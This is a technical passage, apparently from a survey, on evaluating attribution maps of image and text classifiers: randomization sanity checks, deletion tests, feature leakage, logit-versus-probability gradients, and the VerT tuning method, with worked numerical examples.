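Low confidence also complicates a comparison in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023). An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an insertion score of only 0.282 with Grad-CAM, well below that of a network fine-tuned to improve insertion and deletion scores directly. The fine-tuned network had the advantage of being trained on the metrics used to evaluate it, and the adversarially trained network's low confidence may have reduced its score.

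The location of the maps provides more favourable evidence. Nourelahi and colleagues found that adversarial training made gradient-based maps fall on the labelled object more often, but made no significant difference to Grad-CAM or to explainers that hide parts of the image and record the effect. If adversarial training had made the networks rely more on the object, the hiding methods should have improved somewhat too. Plausibly, the ordinary networks already relied mainly on the object, and adversarial training brought the gradient maps into line with this. The gradient maps would then be more faithful, though only at the coarse scale of whole objects.

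In *Smaller is Better*, the road-sign classifiers with cleaner gradient maps did worse on the deletion test. Adversarially trained ResNets had noisier maps than pruned ones, but their accuracy fell faster as the top-ranked pixels were removed, especially over the first half of the removals. Adversarial training had also substantially lowered accuracy on intact images, so the faster fall may again reflect fragile predictions.

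## What randomization tests can show about a regularized model

Deletion tests alter the image, so their results depend partly on how well a network handles missing pixels. Randomization tests keep the image unchanged and scramble the network's weights or training labels. If an attribution map hardly changes afterward, it can't reflect what the network has learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compare the maps of some popular explainers with the outlines drawn by edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The maps and outlines look much alike, so a map can look sensible without depending on the network.

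### Scrambling weights and labels

The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting with the output layer and moving down towards the image. After each step, the tester computes a new map for the same image and compares it with the original. In another version, the tester randomizes a single layer and leaves the others intact. The two versions gave similar results.

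The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same kind on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each such network until it matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images, it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

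They measured the similarity between two maps by the rank correlation of their scores, both with the signs kept and with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares matching patches of two images, and a measure that compares the directions of edges.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets its negative values to zero each time the gradient passes back through a ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. In networks trained on shuffled labels, its maps changed but still highlighted most of the digit. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

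The outline of a bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after the weights in several blocks of an ImageNet network were randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but when signs were included it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The earlier four-input model shows how this can happen. Suppose scrambling changes its weights from (3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1) to (−0.5, 1, 2, −1), and the input is (1, 1, 0, 0). With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by its input, so the map changes from (3, 0.2, 0, 0) to (−0.5, 1, 0, 0). The rank correlation between the two maps is 0.78 ignoring signs and −0.33 including them. The two zeros stay in place whatever the weights, because those inputs are zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and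 text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that multiplying by the input carries the input's pattern into the map, and that the conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

### Criticisms and repairs

An explainer can fail the weight test because of the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even an untrained network may respond mainly to it. A correct map of the trained network could then look much like the untrained network's map. Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label.

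Guided Backprop passed on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network. The evidence is example maps rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to show that Guided Backprop can respond to what a network has learned. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either explainer. Yona and Greenfeld suggest that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate good explainers from bad ones.

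Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight randomization test can contradict deletion tests. They replaced high-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. On this deletion test, Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, which do poorly on the weight randomization test, clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients.

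Part of the explanation is noise. SSIM contains a factor that depends on the covariance between two patches:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps them pass the randomization test.

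The order in which layers are randomized also matters. Randomizing the top layers first leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Suppose every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as every activation in another group of the same size, and the stronger group contributes positively to a unit. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to that unit is at most about 3%.

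Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated strongly with the original scores. Their attribution maps hardly changed either, as expected of faithful maps.

They recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling has an effect, not to rank explainers that pass. They also suggest scrambling from the bottom up might be more informative, because it removes the strongly activated features first.

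*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two variants of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) intended to fix its flaws. Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT replaces similarity scores with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is scrambled at once.

Changing the explainer can also turn a failed randomization test into a pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for layer-wise relevance propagation and for gradients multiplied by the input. It combines the gradients for all classes instead of using only the chosen class's, and sets some pixels' scores to zero. The paper calls for subtler tests because randomizing the weights and corrupting the labels both change a network drastically.

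Papers still use the original weight test, sometimes to support stronger claims than it can justify. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a transformer designed to be interpretable and finds little similarity between the maps before and after scrambling the weights. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and maps that do could still highlight the wrong regions.

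### Why a pass is no evidence for the regularizer

Both tests check whether an explainer depends on the network. Plain gradients depend on it whether the network had ordinary, saliency guided or adversarial training. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the list of weights, so changing the weights changes the map.

An explainer can also pass the test when its map is misleading. The earlier network averages 100 pixels, but a smooth step keeps 90 of them out of its gradient map. Randomizing the network's weights would almost certainly change this map, so the explainer would pass even though the original map omitted most of the pixels the network relied on.

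Comparing the similarity scores of an ordinary network and a regularized one can mislead, because noise in the maps also lowers the score. Suppose each map is the sum of an outline that survives scrambling and random speckle. If the speckle has three times the variance of the outline, the correlation between the maps before and after scrambling is 0.25. If a regularizer cuts the speckle in the trained network's map to a third of the outline's variance, the correlation rises to 0.43, even with the scrambled network's map as speckled as before. The noisier trained map therefore gets the better (lower) score, although neither trained map contains anything the network has learned.

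The complexity score in Efficient MPRT would have the opposite bias if it were used to compare training methods. Scrambling every weight erases the effect of training, so an ordinary network and a regularized one of the same design would then produce equally complex maps on average. The regularized network would show a larger rise in complexity only because its maps started out simpler. The comparison would again favor clean maps, whether or not they were faithful.

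### Tests on regularized networks

Few papers on annotation-free training report a randomization test. Ismail and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues, but they do not scramble weights or labels in any of their main experiments with saliency guided training.

Jiao and colleagues scrambled the weights of one vision transformer layer by layer and reported that its Grad-ECLIP maps changed visibly. They did not measure the change or repeat the test on a network trained without their regularizer. The test supports their conclusion that Grad-ECLIP maps depend on learned weights. An ordinary network would probably have given the same result, so the test is not evidence that the training improved the maps.

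Sarkar and colleagues compared their networks with ordinarily trained ones instead of scrambled ones. On flower photographs, the rank correlation between their networks' integrated-gradient maps and those of the ordinary networks was 0.90, compared with 0.72 for adversarially trained networks. They take a high correlation to mean that their regularizers didn't distort the maps. But a faithful map should have changed if training changed which pixels the network uses, and staying close to the ordinary network's maps has no merit if those maps were misleading. On MNIST, all the correlations were above 0.98, probably in part because integrated gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero in any network.

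The most informative comparison comes from text classification, where *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement and Explanation Guided Training* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called REGEX. REGEX penalizes large input gradients and trains the network to resist small worst-case changes to its inputs. It also masks the words that integrated gradients ranks lowest, and trains attention weights to match the integrated-gradient scores on both the full and the masked text.

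Li and colleagues trained four networks from different random starting weights, with and without REGEX. For each text, they selected the quarter of the words ranked highest by scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Networks compared | Ordinary training | REGEX |
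|---|---|---|
| First and fourth | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Second and third | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| All six pairs of trained networks, average | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Trained and untrained, average of four | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In a text of 100 words, each selection would contain 25 words. An index of 0.34 means that two selections share about 13 of them, and 0.56 means about 18. Two random selections would share about six, giving an index of 0.14. The overlap was therefore above chance even with the untrained network.

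Higher agreement between trained networks could mean that they now rely on more of the same words. That would make their explanations more reproducible, but not necessarily more faithful. For example, if a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", one ordinary network might rely on the first word and another on the second, in which case their maps should disagree.

The regularizer could also produce this agreement by pushing attention towards the same words in every run, whatever those words contribute to the prediction. This is plausible because REGEX trains the attention weights directly, and the explainer in the test uses them. In the extreme case, an explainer that always selected the first quarter of a text would give perfect agreement.

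The comparison with the untrained network rules out an explainer that ignores the network, because such an explainer would select the same words for the trained and untrained networks. REGEX left the overlap between those two selections almost unchanged, so the higher agreement between trained networks must come from something they acquired in training. However, only the layers on top of the "untrained" network's Transformer encoder had random weights.

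More importantly, the untrained network was never regularized with REGEX. If REGEX creates a similar pattern of attention in every network trained with it, regardless of the task, agreement between trained networks will rise while their similarity to an untrained network stays low. The published numbers fit this explanation and the more favourable one equally well.

The deletion results for REGEX are mixed once random words serve as a baseline. Li and colleagues rescale sufficiency so that higher is better. On film-review sentences, scaled attention scored 0.13 higher than random words with ordinary training and 0.38 higher with REGEX. On reviews of Amazon Pantry products, the sufficiency of integrated gradients rose from 0.27 to 0.52 with REGEX, but the score for random words rose from 0.25 to 0.55, so the explainer went from slightly better than chance to slightly worse.

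### Training the regularizer on shuffled labels

A sharper control would train the network with the regularizer on shuffled labels. The images, network and regularizer would stay the same, but the labels would no longer be related to the images. If the maps were still clean and object-shaped, their appearance would come from the regularizer and the images, not from anything the network had learned about the task.

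No published study appears to have run this control on an annotation-free method. The closest precedent for attribution maps, *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020), retrained an ordinary VGG19 on ImageNet photographs with random labels. For a photograph of an ostrich, the retrained network's integrated-gradient map looked completely different from the original network's map, and a comparison of the scores confirmed this.

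*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses similar logic to test a regularizer that reduces memorization, which the paper measures by how well a network can learn random labels. As a control, the paper reshuffles those labels in every epoch, so the network can't learn them but the regularizer's side effects remain. With reshuffled labels, the regularizer no longer improved test accuracy, which suggests that the original gain came from reduced memorization.

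For attribution maps, the control needs four kinds of network. This invented example gives the average Gini index of the gradient maps for each.

| Training | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| With the regularizer | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The regularizer raises the sparsity index by 0.14 with true labels and by 0.13 with shuffled ones, so nearly all of the extra sparsity would appear even without a real task to learn. If the gain with shuffled labels were much smaller, most of the extra sparsity would depend on the true labels. The same comparison would work for the share of a map that falls on the labelled object or for viewers' ratings of trust.

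This result is plausible for several of the methods. Adversarial training, for example, penalizes the L1 norm of the loss gradient whether or not the labels match the images.

Training on shuffled labels can show how much a map's appearance reveals about whether the network learned the task. Clean maps from a network trained this way could still be faithful. To memorize its training images, the network has to distinguish them, and it might do so using a few pixels on the main object. A sparse, object-shaped map would then describe the network correctly.

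The choice of images therefore matters. On MNIST, even a network that memorizes its labels has little to use except the digit, so object-shaped maps would be unsurprising. Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs would be more informative. With true labels, a faithful map should highlight the espresso and not the baboon. With shuffled labels, the network could use either photograph to identify the pair, so the maps should no longer consistently favour the espresso. If they still do, the likely cause is the regularizer or the explainer.

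The regularized network would also have to memorize its shuffled labels, which could be difficult because masking half the pixels or searching for harmful changes may prevent it from learning the details it needs. If it gives every image the same probabilities, the KL term in saliency guided training is zero and the regularizer has no effect. The search-based method of Jiao and colleagues would have a similar problem, because it applies its extra loss only to images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently. The tester would therefore have to compare networks with similar training accuracy, if necessary by weakening the regularizer equally for the true and shuffled labels. Each image would also need to keep the same shuffled label throughout training and in all its augmented copies, or the network would have nothing consistent to memorize.

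## Whether a cleaner map describes the model better

The argument that training for cleaner maps also makes them more faithful has three premises:

1. The speckle in an ordinary gradient map is an error, with high scores on pixels that the network doesn't use.
2. If training lowers the gradient at an input, the network relies less on that input.
3. Users are better off with a new model that has a better explanation.

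Each premise is true in some cases, but none is true in general.

### Is the speckle an error?

If speckle were only noise on top of a roughly correct ranking, the pixels with the largest gradients should still carry more information about an image's class than those with the smallest. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this with DiffROAR, a variant of ROAR. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and made two altered copies of the dataset. One copy kept only the top-ranked share $k$ of each image's pixels, and the other kept only the bottom-ranked share $k$. They trained a new network on each copy and compared accuracy on test images altered in the same way:

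$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (a set of 80,000 photographs in ten broad classes), the score was negative when $k$ was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. Gradients of the loss also gave negative scores when $k$ was below 30%.

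Some ordinary networks did better. Small fully connected networks had positive scores on photographs of house numbers and scored about the same as a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST. With 20% of the pixels kept, the score was about −5 points for a DenseNet-121 but slightly above zero for an InceptionV3 and a VGG-11.

Adversarial training raised the score to about 15 points for all three of these networks. On all four datasets, adversarially trained networks had positive scores for every $k$ below 100%, and larger budgets gave higher scores. This was true whether the budget limited the change to each pixel separately (L∞) or the total length of the change (L2).

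Like ROAR, DiffROAR measures how useful pixels are to a new network, which may not use the same pixels as the original. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the score is uninformative when every pixel carries the same information. The arrangement of the kept pixels may also affect the score. If a map traces an object's outline, the outline itself could help a new network infer the class, as Rong and colleagues found with removal masks. Shah and colleagues got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros, but the outline would still be visible against the noise.

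They therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class.

Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blacking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' maps highlighted only the digit.

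Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map of one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. To test this, they trained ordinary networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always on top, and the gradient maps highlighted only the digit. They also ruled out that speckle is left over from a network's random starting weights. On their four real datasets, gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

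The networks trained with the digit always on top are further evidence that leakage reflects something real about the model. Their maps left the bottom block dark, and when Shah and colleagues moved the digit there, the networks' accuracy fell from 100% to about 55%, close to guessing. The networks trained on both positions could read a digit in either block, and their maps highlighted both.

In a smaller version of the problem, each example has ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine are 0. The model $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$ classifies every example correctly. If $x_2 = 1$, the model's gradient map gives each of the first five inputs a score of 1, although four of them are 0.

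Those four scores are correct descriptions of the model's sensitivity. If an attacker lowers each of the first five inputs by 0.35, the total falls from 1 to −0.75 and the prediction flips. Most of that fall comes from the empty positions. A more robust model could ignore small values:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\big]$$

For the same example, this model's output is 0.5, and its gradient is 1 for $x_2$ and 0 for every other input. After the attack, the output is 0.15, so the prediction is still right. The map is cleaner because the model changed.

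Shah and colleagues found the same contrast in trained networks. On this dataset, an ordinary network with one hidden layer gave equal weight to all five possible positions, while one trained to resist changes of 0.35 highlighted only the position that held the signal. They also proved that leakage can occur even in a classifier with the largest possible margin. For infinitely wide networks of this type, one such classifier has a loss gradient of equal size at every position where the signal can appear and zero everywhere else.

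Other research also treats speckle as a property of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues attribute noisy gradients partly to ReLU networks sometimes relying on individual pixels. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) re-examines feature leakage with integrated gradients and treats it as a weakness of the model that should be reduced by changing the training. Leakage may be difficult to reduce with a general penalty. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), a regularizer based on integrated gradients reduced leakage on BlockMNIST only slightly and noticeably lowered accuracy.

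However, people usually look at a map to find the evidence in the image in front of them. Shah and colleagues accept that gradients in the null block show how the prediction would change if the image changed there, but argue that a viewer could easily conclude that the pattern of lines mattered. For the five-position model, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros identifies the evidence correctly, giving $x_2$ a score of 1 and everything else 0.

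Changing the explainer was not enough on BlockMNIST, though. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three other explainers also highlighted the null block in ordinary networks. One of the three, occlusion, measures how the output changes when patches of the image are hidden, so the lines probably did influence the networks' class scores, but too weakly to change their predictions.

Speckle is therefore an error if the map should show where the evidence in this image lies. If the map should show what the network is sensitive to, speckle can be accurate, and a training method that removes it changes the network rather than correcting the map.

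### Does a smaller gradient mean less reliance?

A classifier first computes a score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits $z_c$ to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the added amount can be any function of the input. It can therefore change the gradients of the logits in any way without changing any prediction.

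For example, one model has the logits $(2x_1, 0)$ and another has $(2x_1 + 5x_2, 5x_2)$. The table compares them at the input (1, 1).

| | $(2x_1, 0)$ | $(2x_1 + 5x_2, 5x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | (2, 0) | (7, 5) |
| Probability of the first class | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of the first probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The two models give the same probabilities for every input, and neither uses $x_2$ to choose between the classes. But the second model's logit map makes $x_2$ look like the most important input. If a regularizer turned the second model into the first, the model's reliance on $x_2$ would not change, but the gradient for $x_2$ would fall from 5 to 0 and the Gini index would rise from 0.21 to 0.5, the maximum for two inputs.

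A deletion test that uses logits would agree with the misleading map. In the second model, setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the first logit from 7 to 2, while setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it only to 5. But deleting $x_2$ has no effect on the first class's probability, while deleting $x_1$ lowers it from 0.88 to 0.5. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend using probabilities or accuracy in deletion tests.

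Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, made this kind of change to a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten, and added the result to every logit, which left the network's probabilities unchanged. In their examples, Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

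The experiment used a deliberately altered network, so it doesn't show how often training produces such a shared term by itself. But ordinary training would not remove the term, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and so its derivative with respect to the term is zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the shared part of the logits may normally contain information about what images look like. If $e^{z_c}$ measures how typical an image is of class $c$, the gradient of $z_c$ shows which changes would make the image more typical. They trained networks to make these gradients match the distribution of real images, and the gradient maps became more structured and did better on their tests. A map could therefore improve because the logits describe images better, even if the network still chooses between classes in the same way. In their main experiment, however, the classification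 did change, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 78.0% to 72.2%.

Defenders of annotation-free training can reply that many of its penalties use probabilities. Saliency guided training compares the probabilities for the original and masked images, so its KL term is the same for both models in the table and does not reward removing the shared $5x_2$. Adversarial training depends on the model only through the loss, and the neural LASSO penalizes gradients of log-probabilities, so neither rewards this change.

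Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the reason from the gradient of a probability:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \sum_i (\delta_{ic} - p_i)\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x}$$

Here $\delta_{ic}$ is 1 when $i = c$ and 0 otherwise. The factors $(\delta_{ic} - p_i)$ sum to zero over $i$, so any term common to every $\partial z_i / \partial x$ cancels.

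The reply works for the penalty but not necessarily for the rest of the method. If a programmer ranks the inputs by logit gradients, saliency guided training would mask $x_1$ in the second model, even though $x_1$ is the only input that affects that model's predictions. If the final map uses logits, the shared term will still appear in the map after training, because nothing in the loss discourages that term.

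Using probabilities for the map as well solves this, but their gradients are close to zero when the network gives one class a probability near 1. Lerma and Lucas therefore think that Grad-CAM may do better with logits, while integrated gradients, which covers a whole path of inputs, may do better with probabilities. With two classes, another option is the difference between the logits, which removes the shared term and has gradients that don't shrink as one class's probability approaches 1.

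Even a penalty on probabilities can lower a pixel's gradient without making the model rely on that pixel less. In the earlier network that averages 100 pixels, a step function makes the gradient zero for 90 of them, although the output still depends on them.

A gradient can also be large when the model relies little on the input feature. Suppose a model adds $0.01\sin(500x_2)$ to one of its logits. This term never changes the logit by more than 0.01, but it can change the gradient by up to 5. A regularizer that removed it would make the map much cleaner while hardly changing the model's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly point out that two models can have similar losses but very different loss gradients.

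A smaller gradient does guarantee less reliance if it is small over a wide enough range. If input $i$ changes from $x_i$ to $x'_i$ while the others stay fixed, the change in the output $F$ is at most

$$|x_i - x'_i| \cdot \max \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where the maximum is over every value between $x_i$ and $x'_i$. A low gradient at $x_i$ alone guarantees nothing about $x'_i$, which is why the large random changes in saliency guided training have an advantage over a plain gradient penalty.

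### Which model does the user need explained?

A cleaner map of a replacement model explains the original model's decisions only if both models produce their outputs for the same reasons. This condition matters to the hospital that wants to understand its current network's diagnosis. Someone who has not yet chosen a model can simply prefer one that is easier to explain.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building models that are easier to explain. It accepts that methods for explaining a finished model can succeed, but says that ordinary training doesn't guarantee it. It also raises the Rashomon problem, which is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well, so a faithful explanation of one can be arbitrary as an account of the task. This also applies to a regularized model, because the regularizer only selects a different one of those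 models.

Verifiability tuning (VerT) is meant to connect the two aims by changing an existing model as little as possible. Deletion tests can produce off-distribution inputs because natural-looking replacements for deleted pixels are hard to find. In *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) address this by choosing a simple replacement and tuning the model to handle it.

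VerT learns a mask $m$ for each training image $x$, with 1 for pixels to keep and 0 for pixels to replace. If $q$ is a plain image in a colour close to the dataset's average, the masked image is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot q$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels. The tuned model $f_v$ starts as a copy of the original model $f_b$, and every mask starts with all its pixels kept. The method then alternates between two steps.

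1. Hold the model fixed and look for small masks that preserve its output, by minimizing $\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|f_v(x) - f_v(\tilde{x})\|_1$. Round the values in the masks to 0 or 1.
2. Hold the masks fixed and adjust the model, by minimizing $\|f_v(x) - f_v(\tilde{x})\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|f_b(x) - f_v(x)\|_1$.

The last term keeps the tuned model's predictions close to the original's. No human marks any pixels, and the method doesn't need class labels, because it copies the original model's outputs.

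Bhalla and colleagues tested VerT on three datasets. The first, Hard MNIST, places a digit on a coloured background with smaller distracting digits and patches of noise. The second contains chest X-rays, with a faint patch of noise added to the healthy ones. The third contains photographs of faces sorted by hair colour. The tuned models gave the same prediction as the originals on at least 99.5% of the unaltered images in each dataset.

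The tuned models also became more tolerant of masking. When Bhalla and colleagues masked the Hard MNIST pixels that were irrelevant by design, the original model's probabilities changed by 0.107 in total, compared with 0.027 for the tuned model. A model trained on random masks did worse than either, at 0.167. This suggests that training on random masks, which several groups have proposed for deletion tests, doesn't always make a model handle missing pixels well.

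The maps describe the tuned model fairly well. On the photographs of faces, masking the least important 60% of pixels left the model's accuracy at 96.7%. Masking a random 60% lowered accuracy to 82.6%, and masking the most important 60% lowered it to 39.2%. The training directly rewards high accuracy when the least important pixels are masked, but it doesn't directly reward low accuracy when the most important ones are. All three tests used the same model, so a difference between models can't explain the gap.

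The X-rays allow a rare check on whether the maps also describe the original model. When Bhalla and colleagues moved the noise patch from the healthy images to the pneumonia images, the original model's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so it must have relied on the patch. They scored each map by dividing the area shared by its top pixels and the patch by the total area the two covered. VerT scored 0.821, against 0.528 for the best of the other explainers and 0.017 for plain gradients. The low score for gradients may be another case of leakage, because the patch appeared at random positions along the top of the image.

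Bhalla and colleagues also tested VerT on models that had been trained, with no loss of accuracy, to have meaningless gradients in the top-left corner. On Hard MNIST, the score for plain gradients fell from 0.117 to 0.002, while VerT's fell only from 0.461 to 0.454. These models are further evidence that training can change a gradient map without changing how well the network does its task.

Still, two models can agree on every ordinary input for different reasons. If $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, an original model that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and a tuned model that computes $2x_1$ make the same predictions. A map showing only $x_1$ correctly describes the tuned model but not the original. Bhalla and colleagues prove that their method can recover the informative pixels, but they assume that leaving out any of those pixels makes the class harder to predict, which excludes duplicate inputs. They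 also note that attribution is useless when the whole input is informative, as it is for the model that averages 100 pixels.

VerT is therefore most useful to someone who can adopt the tuned model. The 99.5% agreement is encouraging, but for a map to explain the original model, the two models would also have to respond alike when the inputs omitted from the map change. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments, VerT's maps generally beat gradient-based maps in deletion tests on the original models too, which suggests that the explanations carry over at least partly.

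### Faithfulness without extra sparsity

Adversarial training can be used to separate sparsity from faithfulness, because its effect on sparsity depends on how it limits the changes to an image. In Shah and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, both L∞ and L2 training gave positive DiffROAR scores, which rose as larger changes were allowed. But on the same dataset, Lunk and colleagues found that only L∞ training made the gradient maps sparser.

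The results suggest that L2 training can make the ranking of pixels more informative without concentrating the scores. This is possible because measures of sparsity ignore position. The maps (3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 3) are equally sparse, but if a model depends mainly on its first input, only the first map is faithful. Maps can also be sparser without being much more informative. Gong and colleagues' sparsest maps scored barely better on DiffROAR than maps from ordinary training, so sparsity may not be what makes a map faithful.

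The evidence is indirect, though. Shah and colleagues used ResNet-50s for their main CIFAR-10 results, while Lunk and colleagues used ResNet-18s, and neither group measured both DiffROAR and sparsity. DiffROAR also depends on what a new network can learn from the pixels, so a higher score doesn't prove that a map describes its own network better.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation without sparsity for the maps of robust networks. They argue that these networks respond less to changes that make an image unrealistic than to changes that turn it into another realistic image. The gradient then points mostly towards realistic changes, which people find easier to recognise. In the five-position example, adding faint marks at every empty position would be an unrealistic change, and it doesn't affect the robust model's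 output.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju found that this property correlated well with how closely a network's gradients resembled those of models trained to generate images. They also identified a range in which robustness is excessive. But resemblance to a generative model measures whether a gradient looks like a plausible change to the image, and a network could have such gradients and still rely on other pixels.
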